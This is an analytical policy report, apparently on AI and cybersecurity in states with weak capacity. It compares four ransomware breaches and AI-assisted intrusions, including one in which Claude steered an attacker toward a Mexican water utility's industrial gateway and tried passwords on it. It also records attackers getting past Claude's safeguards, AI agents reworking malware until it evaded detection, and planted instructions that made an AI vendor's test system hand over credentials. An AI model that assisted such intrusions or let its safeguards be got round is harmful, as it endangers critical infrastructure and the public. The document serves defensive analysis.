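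Publishing only sector-wide percentages would avoid most of the danger of helping attackers, who learn little from knowing that a quarter of a province's clinics passed. Attackers already search the internet for exposed plant controllers, so a national team that ran the same search and published the monthly total would tell them nothing new. A donor could also ask for an operator's results in confidence and make an AI grant depend on them, regardless of the country's tier.

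## What caused breaches in states with limited capacity

Operators rarely publish their restore times or patch delays, but some of these facts can become public after a large breach. Four recent breaches hit public systems in Costa Rica, Albania, Indonesia and South Africa, and none of them depended on AI. The evidence is much better for Costa Rica and Albania, where security companies, foreign investigators and a hospital doctor published accounts. For Indonesia and South Africa, most of it comes from statements officials made while the systems were still down or had just been restored.

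### Costa Rica, 2022

On 11 April 2022, an intruder entered the network of Costa Rica's finance ministry with stolen credentials for its virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect from outside. *Anatomy of Attack*, written by Kremez, Boguslavskiy and Smith for AdvIntel, a security company that could see the attackers' commands, follows the next five days. The intruder collected passwords, eventually including those of the network's most powerful administrators, which gave access to every computer on the connected networks. Copying the ministry's files out took most of the remaining time. The attackers then released ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can sell the key.

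The ministry had a well-known security product on its computers, but the attackers' custom software got past it. Kremez and colleagues consider the attack otherwise fairly unsophisticated. It spread because the network was "flat", with few internal divisions, and because the ministry had set up some shared folders wrongly. The attackers also exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2020. AdvIntel, which sells this kind of monitoring, watched from the attackers' side, so its account is better on what the intruders did than on what the ministry's staff noticed.

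AdvIntel included the intrusion in its daily report of 15 April. According to Americas Quarterly's *The Dramatic Cyberattack That Put Latin America on Alert*, Jorge Mora, the country's top official for digital governance, learned of it two days later, on Easter Sunday, from a message about an international monitor's warning. By then the intruder had been inside for six days.

Lawfare reports that the attacks affected 27 public bodies, nine of them severely. The finance ministry's tax declaration platform went down and customs lost services, which delayed imports and exports. SC Media reports that the ministry reset its network and restored more than 3,000 computers from backups, but it took two months to bring back its tax platforms, according to Q Costa Rica.

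The second wave of ransomware attacks hit Costa Rica's social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, on 31 May 2022. *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, attributes the first wave to the criminal group Conti and the second to another, Hive, both reportedly based in Russia. The fund had six weeks' warning and had started installing microCLAUDIA, a Spanish tool that blocks ransomware, but had not finished. Leandro Ulloa (2023), in *Ataque cibernético al Hospital Ciudad Neily, Caja Costarricense Seguro Social, acciones realizadas*, counts 847 damaged servers out of 996, and 9,600 infected computers and tablets out of 39,650. Every infected machine either lacked the tool or had an outdated version. This suggests the unfinished installation made the damage worse, but the paper does not count the unprotected machines that escaped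 because they were switched off, so it can't show how much the tool would have prevented.

Leandro Ulloa, a doctor, describes the attack from a 77-bed hospital that serves about 50,000 people. The attack damaged nine of the hospital's ten servers, and those nine also stored the backups of its computers. Staff shut everything down and went back to paper. Laboratory workers processed samples by hand, the pharmacy filled prescriptions a day late, and outpatients had to wait for a call to get their next appointment. Surgeons did only day cases and priority operations. Working by hand kept emergency care going, but the hospital could not handle its usual number of patients. It had its patient records, laboratory and pharmacy systems back by the end of August, three months after the attack.

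Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of about thirteen. An often-quoted figure for direct losses is $125 million, while a World Bank study puts the cost at 2.4% of a year's GDP, which would be roughly $1.7 billion. The study's overview gives no calculation for its figure, so the true cost remains uncertain.

Costa Rica became the first country to declare a national emergency over a cyberattack. It accepted help from Spain, the United States and Israel, according to the Council of Europe's *Costa Rica, breve reseña sobre el incidente, tratamiento y respuesta*, and Mora told Lawfare that such cooperation was critical. The government also ordered public bodies to report incidents to the national response team, including those they thought they had under control. A survey by the technology ministry then found that 51 institutions had no backup policy and 86 did not test whether they could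 restore their data. One person who worked on the recovery told Q Costa Rica that some bodies had nobody working on cybersecurity.

### Albania, 2022

In Albania, the intruders had access for about 14 months before they did any visible damage. They got in around May 2021 through an internet-facing server running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft, which the Albanian government called in to investigate, found that the server still had a flaw known since 2019 (Microsoft, 2022). The intruders strengthened their access using a service account that wrongly had administrator rights.

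FBI and CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022) reports that within six months of breaking in, the intruders were searching mailboxes and had created a new email account with high privileges. Around the eighth month they probably copied between 3 and 20 gigabytes of mail. About two months before the destructive attack, they connected through the government's VPN with two compromised accounts and scanned the network. They launched the ransomware on 15 July 2022, and when defenders reacted, they switched to a wiper, a program that permanently destroys data. Microsoft attributes the attack to groups sponsored by the Iranian state and describes it as retaliation for Albania's sheltering of an Iranian opposition group.

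Albania suffered less damage than Costa Rica. Its state IT agency, AKSHI, cut off all government systems as soon as it saw the wiper, and only about 10% of them were damaged, according to the Council of Europe's *Threats, trends and impact of ransomware attacks in Albania* (2022), a set of Albanian slides. The shutdown also took the public portal e-Albania offline, so the defence caused part of the outage. After three weeks, 1,214 of its 1,225 services worked again. On 9 September, attackers also struck the police's entirely separate network, and border crossings and airports lost their computers for a few days.

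Accounts of the backups conflict. Anila Hoxha reports for the Albanian fact-checking site Faktoje that the government restored the wiped systems from backups. Albanian Daily News' *Hackers 'Decimated' Albania due to Weak Protection* quotes unnamed government sources who were still missing important documents a week after the attack. Both could be true if some ministries kept files outside the central backups. The government does not seem to have published what the attack cost.

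According to Hoxha, Albania had acquired the server with European Union funds for candidate countries, and AKSHI gave it space in the government data centre but had not installed it and did not manage or monitor it. The project also left no money or clear responsibility for long-term maintenance. AP's *Albanian IT staff charged with negligence over cyberattack* reports that prosecutors nevertheless charged five AKSHI employees with abuse of post, which carries up to seven years in prison, for failing to check the system and update its antivirus software. The security rules AKSHI accused them of ignoring date from January 2022, eight months after the intruders got in.

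Albania then spent heavily on institutions. It raised the number of organisations on its critical infrastructure list from 140 to 289, and its cybersecurity authority grew from 24 staff to 85. But Hoxha found that the authority's new 30-person operations centre monitored only six critical infrastructures and had no legal power to intervene in an incident. The authority also refused to publish its incident reports because they described weaknesses that attackers could use.

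An EU project has since given AKSHI software that scans web pages for flaws, according to the EU Delegation to Albania. Attackers still got into a large mobile phone company and parliament's website at the end of 2023. In a later attack on the city of Tirana, they disabled 55 municipal services and published a list of weak, reused passwords, according to Politiko.

### Indonesia and South Africa, 2024

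On 20 June 2024, ransomware disabled the Indonesian government's temporary data centre in Surabaya. More than 200 public bodies kept systems there, so one attack hit all of them, a common-mode failure. Airport immigration desks lost access to their computer systems, and queues formed. A group called Brain Cipher demanded $8 million, which the government refused to pay.

Indonesia's national cyber agency said someone began trying to turn off the Windows security software late on 17 June, about two days before the destructive activity began. Nobody stopped the attack in that time. Hadi Tjahjanto, then the coordinating minister for security, said in July that investigators had traced the attack to one user's handling of a password. The government has not published a full forensic report, so it's unclear how the password leaked or when the intruder first used it.

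Hinsa Siburian, head of the cyber agency, told parliament that 98% of the data in the centre had no backup. The communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, said the ministry had offered agencies optional backup space, but they had gone without because of tight budgets. The immigration service recovered within days by moving its systems to Amazon's cloud, but many other bodies had no data to move. In early July the attackers apologised and released the decryption key for free. The official responsible for the data centre resigned, the president ordered an audit of government data centres, and the ministry promised to make backups compulsory. There is no official total for the cost.

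Two days after the Indonesian attack, South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service discovered ransomware in its network. The service runs about 265 laboratories and does the testing for public hospitals and clinics, which most South Africans use. Its chief executive, Koleka Mlisana, told staff that the attackers had deleted parts of the system, including on the backup server, and that the service would have to rebuild them.

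The laboratories could still test samples but could not send results to doctors electronically, so staff phoned in the urgent ones. Doctors went without normal online access to results for weeks, and in July the health minister, Aaron Motsoaledi, put the backlog at about 6.3 million tests. The service said early on that its main database of patient results had survived, while a group called BlackSuit claimed to have stolen 1.2 terabytes of data. In its statements at the time, the service did not say how the attackers got in, how long they had been there, or what the attack cost in total.

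| | Costa Rica | Albania | Indonesia | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry route | Stolen VPN credentials (finance ministry) | Unpatched server | One user's password, details unpublished | Unpublished |
| Time unnoticed | About six days (finance ministry) | About 14 months | At least two days | Unpublished |
| Spread | 27 public bodies, nine severely | About 10% of government systems | More than 200 public bodies | National laboratory network |
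| Backups | Worked at the finance ministry, damaged at one hospital | Mostly worked, by official account | Missing for 98% of the data | Partly deleted by the attackers |
| Length of disruption | Two to three months | About three weeks for most services | Days for immigration, longer elsewhere | Weeks |
| Cost | $125 million to 2.4% of GDP | Unpublished | No official total | Unpublished |

### Which causes AI could have changed

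The next table sorts the causes and gives an editorial judgement on each. It covers AI that the operator uses for defence and any other AI system connected to the same network, such as an office assistant.

| Cause | Where it mattered | Would defensive AI have helped? | Effect of another AI system on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw left unpatched | Albania; to a lesser extent, Costa Rica's finance ministry | Little difference, since an ordinary scanner finds such flaws | Slightly worse, with one more product to patch |
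| Stolen credentials | Costa Rica's finance ministry; later stages in Albania; probably Indonesia | Possibly, if it could block a suspicious login at once | Worse if the same login controls the AI |
| No segmentation | Costa Rica's finance ministry | Little difference, though it could isolate single machines | Much worse if the AI connects systems that were separate |
| Missing or exposed backups | Indonesia; South Africa; a Costa Rican hospital | No difference | Worse if the AI can change or delete files |
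| Slow detection | Albania; perhaps Indonesia | Yes, if somebody acted on the alert | Little difference |
| Unclear responsibility | Albania; Indonesia | No difference | Worse, with one more system that nobody owns |

Slow detection is the best argument for using AI to compensate for weak cybersecurity capacity. In Albania, a tool that noticed the new privileged mail account or the gigabytes leaving the mail server could have saved some of the government's correspondence. Noticing the intruders at any point before July 2022 might also have prevented the destruction. But the FBI and CISA recommend something much simpler, watching for unusually large transfers from the mail server, which a fixed rule can do without AI. AI would probably add more where no single event looks odd and the pattern emerges only from many small ones.

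AKSHI did not monitor the donated server, so a monitoring tool that covered only AKSHI's own systems would have missed the break-in there. It might still have detected the intruders when they moved on to the mail system.

Detection was harder in Costa Rica. The intruder evaded the finance ministry's existing security product, and defenders had five days to respond, in a week when many offices were closing for Easter. Software would have had to recognise the stolen VPN login and close the connection without waiting for approval. Limited adoption would allow this because the action is easy to reverse. However, two-factor authentication on the VPN would probably have stopped the login at lower cost and without false alarms.

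The attackers in Indonesia gave a more obvious signal when they tried to switch off a computer's security software. A simple alert can report such an attempt, which would have given staff about two days to respond. It isn't public whether an alert went out, but if one did, a better detector would not have changed the outcome.

No defensive tool could have replaced the backups. AI might have identified the agencies that had none, but the communications ministry already knew that backup was optional and that some agencies had not paid for it. At the South African laboratories, it mattered most whether an intruder on the main network could reach the backup server, and an engineer can prevent that by disconnecting the server from that network.

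Lack of ownership is probably the cause that matters most for AI projects in these states. Albania's weak point was a donated system that had a launch budget and a place in the data centre, but nobody responsible for updating it. A donor could easily fund an AI system in the same way, even though it would need updates, permission reviews and someone accountable for it long after the project closed. Without that upkeep, even a defensive tool could become an unpatched system that attackers exploit.

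An AI system might have done much of the intruders' work in these cases. In Albania they spent months searching mailboxes and looking for administrators. An assistant able to read all staff mail, like the one the hypothetical utility considered, could have shortened that search. In Costa Rica the intruders already controlled every connected machine, so an assistant would have given them little extra access. But an agent able to approve customs clearances or salary payments could have let them use that access to do new kinds of harm.

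In an unsigned analysis, ODINT notes that Diella, the Albanian government's AI system, runs on AKSHI's infrastructure, and doubts that AKSHI has repaired that infrastructure thoroughly enough. The analysis relies on public sources and is weak evidence about the current state of those systems. The government could answer this doubt by having the systems independently tested and publishing the result.

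### What four breaches leave out

All four of these states suffered a disaster, so we can't tell from these cases how often the same weaknesses lead to one. Costa Rica's survey provides some evidence. It found 94 institutions that had never audited the security of their servers, while the attacks affected 27 public bodies, so at least 67 institutions with unaudited servers had no publicly reported breach. Skipping audits may still have raised the risk a great deal, but we can't tell by how much from the number of victims.

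Successful defences mostly go unseen. Hoxha mentions attacks on some Albanian commercial banks that caused no damage, but doesn't explain what stopped them. It could have been a divided network, an alert employee, an AI tool or an attacker who lost interest. A company that sells defensive AI can point to attacks its product blocked, but nobody knows how many would have failed anyway. Claims for ordinary controls have the same problem, because investigators can see that a victim had no network segmentation but seldom study similar organisations where segmentation worked.

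The four cases also over-represent disruptive attacks. Victims of ransomware know they have been attacked, but a spy's copying of a health ministry's records may never be detected or counted. Leaks of citizens' data and government documents were already publicly known in Albania, as Albanian Daily News reports, but investigators traced the long theft of government mail only after the attackers had gone on to destroy data.

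### The World Bank's count of incidents

*Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (Vergara Cobos, 2024), a World Bank study, is the broadest attempt to look beyond single cases. Researchers used AI to search millions of online news articles in 98 languages and identified more than 30,000 cyber incidents over a decade. They combined these with a University of Maryland database, spanning about 190 countries and 21 industries in total. The method covers countries that publish no official statistics, but it counts only incidents that somebody disclosed and a journalist then reported.

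Disclosed incidents grew by an average of 21% a year between 2014 and 2023, which would mean a more than fivefold rise in the yearly number if compounded over the nine years. Growth was fastest in upper-middle-income countries, at 37% a year, compared with 22% in high-income and 17% in lower-middle-income countries. Latin America and the Caribbean had the fastest growth of any region, at 25%. In developing countries, which the study defines as all those below high income, about 30% of disclosed incidents hit public administration. Only 41% of incidents there had mainly financial motives, and most of the rest involved protest, political espionage or sabotage. In high-income countries, 80% had mainly financial motives.

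Public administration may look more exposed than it is. Vergara Cobos notes that developing countries often don't require private companies to disclose breaches. A government portal that goes offline makes the news, but a private hospital or power company may be able to keep a breach secret.

The study estimates that more than 40% of incidents go unreported. This affects the trend as well as the total, because the reported share can change over time. In a hypothetical case where news outlets picked up 20% of incidents in 2014 and 60% in 2023, the number of reported incidents would have tripled even if the true number had stayed the same. Dividing the fivefold rise by three would leave true growth of about 7% a year instead of 21%. Vergara Cobos considers it unlikely that changes in reporting explain all of the growth, and a substantial rise remains in this example too.

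Over the decade, incidents more than tripled in countries that started with low cybersecurity commitments and doubled in those that started with high ones. This gives some support to putting foundations first. But commitment was measured by scores on the ITU's index, which reflect arrangements more than results. Countries with low scores may also have moved more services online in that time, which would have given attackers more targets however good the defences were.

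GDP per person could rise by about 1.5% in a developing country that moved from the quarter of countries with the most major disclosed incidents, around 50 in a decade, to the quarter with the fewest, around 7. In a country with an income of $5,000 per person, that would be $75 a year per person.

The 1.5% figure is an estimated difference between countries with many incidents and countries with few, and no government has tested it by cutting its incidents from 50 to 7. Weak institutions could lower a country's income and also make attacks more likely, which would make incidents look more harmful than they are. Digitalisation could hide some of the harm, because it raises income and also creates more targets. Countries with a free press will also disclose more of their incidents, which distorts the comparison. The overview cites a forthcoming paper by Vergara Cobos and three colleagues for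 the estimate but does not explain how they separated these effects, so 1.5% is better read as a rough indication than as a return a ministry can expect.

The study also notes that 1.5% exceeds the productivity gain that the economist Daron Acemoglu expected from a decade of AI. This comparison is weak evidence that a poor state should put security first. Acemoglu made his estimate in 2024, when AI could do far less than it can in late 2026, and other economists already expected larger gains. The two figures also don't describe a choice between alternatives, because a country can't buy 43 fewer incidents at a known price, and it may be able to use AI in a tax office while it pays for backups at the hospitals.

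## Does delay protect a state whose attackers already use AI?

The breaches in Costa Rica, Albania, Indonesia and South Africa did not depend on AI. Attackers have since started using it, and those who favor using AI to compensate for weak security capacity conclude that a state gains no protection by going without it. If the hypothetical water utility turns down its vendor, the next intruder can still use a model to write tools and search the network. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 help test this argument. The main question in each is whether the victim's own choices about AI made any difference.

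### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

In January 2026, an intruder got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico, as part of a campaign against Mexican public bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit Security, a young security company, recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine the files related to the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the firm's analysts reviewed more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

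The attacker used two commercial AI products: Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write it up in Spanish. The methods were all publicly known, but Claude revised the tools whenever something failed, and Dragos estimates that this cut days or weeks of development to hours.

The attacker told Claude to survey the office network and did not mention pumps or control systems. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the plant and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment. It recognised the gateway as a route towards the plant, classed it as valuable because water is critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. A single password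 protected the gateway's login page. Claude compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them in two automated rounds. Both failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

Dragos does not explain why the attempted passwords failed. The simplest explanation is that the utility had replaced the default password with a hard-to-guess one. If so, that password kept a data thief away from the equipment of a large city's water system. Better network segmentation would have kept the login page out of the intruder's reach.

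Dragos concludes that AI added no new capability against operational technology (OT). Its investigators have not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt plants, and the attacker in Monterrey showed no real knowledge of OT. The attacker learned from Claude that a plant was there and worth attacking. The conclusion is limited because the attacker never got past the login page, so the case can't show what Claude would have done beyond it.

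Dragos also concludes that basic controls now matter more, since attackers can use AI to quickly apply well-known methods to weak logins and exposed systems. WaterISAC, the American water sector's security body, gives its members much the same advice in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. But Dragos expects prevention alone to become less effective as models improve, and wants operators to monitor their plant networks too. Dragos sells such monitoring, and a utility with one engineer will find it harder to carry out than basic controls.

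Basic controls matter more partly because of how many attackers AI can direct towards the plant. Far more attackers break into office systems than understand plants, as Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out, and AI can direct the larger group towards the plant. Suppose 200 intruders a year get into the office networks of a country's utilities, and a quarter of these utilities have an open gateway to the plant. If only four of the intruders know enough to look for the plant, one gets in. If AI points it out to 100 of them, 25 get in, even though none has become better at operating pumps. Closing most of the gateways, so that only one utility in twenty has an open one, would reduce the 25 to five.

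### How far to trust the Mexican evidence

Gambit counts nine government bodies among the victims of the wider campaign, while Dragos counts 11 as well as the utility. Gambit's report, as summarised in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, puts the theft at 195 million identities and tax records, along with 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the first figure, if right, must include companies, dead people or duplicates. Gambit also found that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. Claude refused some requests and asked for evidence of authorisation, but the attackers got round its safeguards in 40 minutes.

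Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. But an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company had investigated the claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. This is good evidence that somebody misused Claude, but not of how much data they took. Gambit had a reason to seek attention, since it had announced $61 million in funding the week before.

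Similar attacks have affected water utilities other than Monterrey's. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a campaign that affected a transport organisation, federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. During one intrusion in April 2026, the attackers struggled to copy the files they wanted and tried a series of numbered scripts until one worked. Unit 42 infers from this that a language model was helping them. The attackers had also left their AI chat interface exposed on the internet, which helped the researchers track them. They were evidently not experts, and AI helped them get past mistakes that might once have ended the attempt.

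### Two espionage campaigns

A government technology authority in North Africa lost more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The attackers stole VPN credentials, as in Costa Rica, and used them to take over the authority's central account server. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Russian state espionage.

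AI agents automated much of the group's work, from preparing deceptive emails to sorting stolen data. They also monitored whether security products had detected the group's software and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Antivirus software that recognises known threats would therefore protect a ministry less than before. But the group still got into the authority with stolen credentials, and requiring a second proof of identity would probably have made those credentials much harder to use. Anthropic does not say whether the VPN required one.

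More than 20 organisations appear in the group's plans and operations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, so the North African authority was an exception. Anthropic argues that AI reduces the labour each attack requires, making it worthwhile to attack targets that would once have been ignored. This matters to a small state that expects to be left alone because it has few enemies. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) notes that some 45 African governments already run digital services. It also quotes Justin Hornsby, an information executive, who still sees some human involvement in most intrusions.

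The Vietnamese case is older and involved less automation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Chinese group that used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. The group used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst in 12 of the 14 categories of attacker activity in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue. It appears to have compromised major telecoms providers, government databases and systems for managing agriculture, probably to collect intelligence. The group was already skilled, so it's hard to tell how much of this it could have done without AI. The case also doesn't show that Vietnam's defences were unusually weak, since state-backed groups break into well-defended organisations too.

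### What 832 banned accounts add

Companies usually choose to publish their more striking cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

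Most of these attackers used AI to prepare their attacks. About 69% used it to help develop tools, mainly malware, while only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 scored about ten points higher on average than the others. The attacker in Monterrey, who had Claude working inside the utility's network, resembles these 54 more than the typical attacker.

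An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. A state can therefore no longer assume that only a few expert groups can do it serious harm.

The accounts are not a random sample, because they include only attackers whom Anthropic caught and whose actions it knew enough about. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk. Their score measures how worrying an account is, not whether its attacks succeeded, and they don't compare victims, so the study can't show whether AI harms weakly defended states more than others. It also ends in March 2026, just before the strongest hacking models appeared.

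### Less time to patch and less time to notice

Adrian and colleagues report that the time between a flaw's publication and the first confirmed attack using it has shortened markedly. Their chart, which covers 2018 to early 2026, also shows that attackers used a growing share of exploited flaws on or before the day of publication. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, since the chart starts years before attackers had capable models.

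Suppose the hypothetical utility patches its plant twice a year, during planned outages. It could often patch a flaw before attacks began if they came many months after the flaw became public, but no patching schedule it could manage will be fast enough if they begin on the same day. In that case, protection depends on segmentation and on keeping the equipment off the internet.

Intruders also work faster once they are inside. Anthropic reports breaches that took two to three hours, including one in which an intruder used a single stolen login token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The intruder at Costa Rica's finance ministry in 2022 needed about five days.

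This makes a large difference to an operator with one engineer, who works eight hours a day, five days a week. A five-day breach always includes some working hours. A three-hour breach that starts at a random moment has about a 67% chance of falling entirely outside them, because only 55 of the week's 168 hours are starting times that would make it overlap with a shift. Supporters of AI as compensation can fairly use this to argue for automatic responses, but it is an equally good argument for controls that work while the engineer is off duty, such as segmentation and two-factor authentication.

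None of the operations in Anthropic's September report depended on a technique new to defenders. The attackers used stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and deceptive emails, and AI did much of the work that used to require a team.

### AI attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on simulated networks that it builds. The models' results improved quickly in 2026.

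| Simulated network | What the model faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company, with entry already given | Claude Mythos Preview solved it first, in April; a newer version managed 6 of 10 attempts by May |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control equipment, with entry already given | The newer Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts by May, the first model to do so |
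| Zero Energy | Stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, published in December |

The results for the two easier networks come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and the Zero Energy result from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models solved Zero Energy without human help, by routes its designers had not intended. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

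Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

The missing security team is a serious reason to doubt that the result would carry over to a large bank, but a much weaker one for the hypothetical utility, where nobody watches the network either. The safeguards are more reassuring because members of the public can't simply switch them off, though the attackers in Mexico got around Claude's in less than an hour.

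Such safeguards also protect less once similar models are free to download, because nobody can ban people from using a model on their own computers. AISI found that leading downloadable models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, models as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which AISI was testing in September 2026, could be free to download by about spring 2027.

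Waiting also means facing stronger attackers later. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by the time an expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows almost sixfold in a year, and models released that spring exceeded the trend. AISI does not treat the trend as a forecast. Still, a ministry that plans to spend three years preparing for AI shouldn't assume that attackers in 2029 will be only as capable as those in 2026.

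### Are obscure systems still safer?

Some operators run software so unusual that few attackers have seen it. Adrian and colleagues at the IMF list the "more limited effectiveness of AI against bespoke systems" among the factors that reduce the danger to developing economies. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. Its September report says "security through obscurity" (being safe because few people know or understand a system) is no longer viable, since AI makes unusual configurations easy to understand and exploit.

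If Anthropic is right, an operator that turns down AI and keeps its unusual old systems is less protected than it may think. But replacing those systems with standard products could make the operator easier to attack, if the IMF authors are right.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "obscure", which can describe a system that an attacker is unlikely to notice or one that nobody outside has studied. The gateway in Monterrey was obscure to the attacker, but it was a commercial product with published vendor documentation, and Claude recognised it and read up on it within hours. The case therefore supports Anthropic's view about systems that go unnoticed. It doesn't test the IMF paper's claim, which concerns software written for one or a few banks, with no public manual or record of earlier flaws.

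The IMF note does not test that claim, and another passage in the note counts against it. That passage warns that AI can find flaws in old or specialised code written in languages that few human attackers know, which widens the range of targets. The Zero Energy result also weakens the note's case a little, because the models found routes that nobody had planted.

Attackers' incentives may protect custom-built systems more than any weakness of AI does. An attacker can use a flaw in a popular product against thousands of victims, whereas a flaw in one rural bank's payment program gives access only to that bank. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose automated search for flaws concentrated on major security products and network devices. But this protection weakens as searches get cheaper, and it disappears when an attacker is targeting that particular bank. An operator would be unwise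 to rely on obscurity, but it needn't rush to replace a working system just because it is unusual.

### What delay avoids

In all three cases, the attackers went after connected systems that the victims already had.

| | Monterrey water utility | North African technology authority | Vietnamese infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Unknown, with no apparent OT knowledge | Probably linked to the Russian state | Chinese, apparently state-backed |
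| Harm | Office network compromised, plant not reached | Identity records and company data stolen | Telecoms, government and agricultural systems apparently compromised |
| Entry through the victim's own AI | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Main witness | Gambit and Dragos | Anthropic | Anthropic |

As far as anyone has reported, refusing AI would not have kept any of these attackers out. The compensation side is right that a state with email, VPNs and online registers is exposed to attackers' AI whether or not it uses AI itself. Delay avoids only the risk that the state's own AI would add, and that risk had no visible role in these cases.

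The victim's own AI does play a part in some other attacks. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole companies' keys to AI services and then ran further attacks at the victims' expense, in one case for about three weeks. Another attacker planted instructions in an AI vendor's test system, which then handed over credentials. The victims were mostly technology companies, which had connected more AI to their systems than a typical waterworks has. As operators of critical systems adopt more AI, they will face more of this risk too.

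In an invented example, attackers with AI have a 20% chance of seriously breaching the hypothetical utility in a given year with its current defences. The leak forecaster, which reads only exported data, might add half a percentage point, and an assistant with access to all mail and files might add five. Refusing the forecaster would avoid about 2% of the resulting risk, and refusing the assistant would avoid 20%. Closing the pump contractor's login and requiring a second proof of identity might halve the original 20%, whichever offer the utility accepted. On these numbers, delay does little to protect the utility from attackers' AI but is a reasonable precaution against the more powerful product.

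Those who argue that AI can compensate for weak cybersecurity capacity still have to show that adopting it would protect the utility. The fact that delay is a weak defence doesn't prove this. In the three cases, the best-documented defence was a password that attackers failed to get past, and AI is not known to have played any part in it.

Most of this evidence comes from AI companies and security firms. Anthropic can see how attackers use its own models but not how they use models they have downloaded, and it has an interest in showing that it catches them. Dragos and Unit 42 belong to companies that sell protection. The North African authority is unnamed, so outsiders can't check what it lost. "None reported" in the table therefore means that people watching the attackers saw no sign of the victim's AI. Victims could resolve this uncertainty by publishing how the intruders got in and what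 AI the victims were running at the time, but Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have so far only dismissed the reports.

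## How AI inside a critical system changes its attack surface and its failures

No one has reported that the attackers in Mexico, North Africa and Vietnam got in through their victims' own AI. But an operator that installs AI gives future attackers that option, and it also adds ways for its systems to fail without an attack. Ordinary controls limit most of these risks, so the same product can be fairly safe at an operator that has those controls and dangerous at one that lacks them.

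### New links into the plant

A demand forecaster needs the plant's readings, which the hypothetical water utility keeps in its historian on the OT side. The installer can set up the transfer as a pull or a push. In a pull design, a server in the office logs in to the historian every fifteen minutes and copies the new readings. The firewall then has to accept connections into the plant, and the server has to store a plant password, so an intruder who takes over the server gets the password and a route into the plant. In a push design, the historian sends a file out to a buffer network, where the AI collects it, so nothing in the plant has to accept a connection from outside.

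The allied guidance on AI in plants recommends the push design. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber agencies that led the guidance, also warn that gathering operational data in one place can help an attacker plan a more precise attack on the equipment. A one-way flow doesn't remove that risk.

Network segmentation is the most important control here. A strictly one-way connection out of the control network works for a forecasting model, because an operator can read its advice on a screen and act on it, but not for an AI agent that runs pumps, which must send commands back in.

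If an operator hasn't segmented its network, a new link for the AI probably adds little risk, because an intruder can already get from the billing computers to the pumps. The link adds more risk at a plant whose networks were well separated before. A badly defended operator therefore shouldn't be reassured that the link adds little risk, since that is true only because the plant was already exposed.

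### Credentials that work without a password

An AI product that reads a company's mail or customer records usually holds an OAuth token, which the other service accepts in place of a password without asking for a second proof of identity each time. Many products also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens, so their access can last until somebody revokes it. Two-factor authentication would probably have stopped the VPN login at Costa Rica's finance ministry, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen token.

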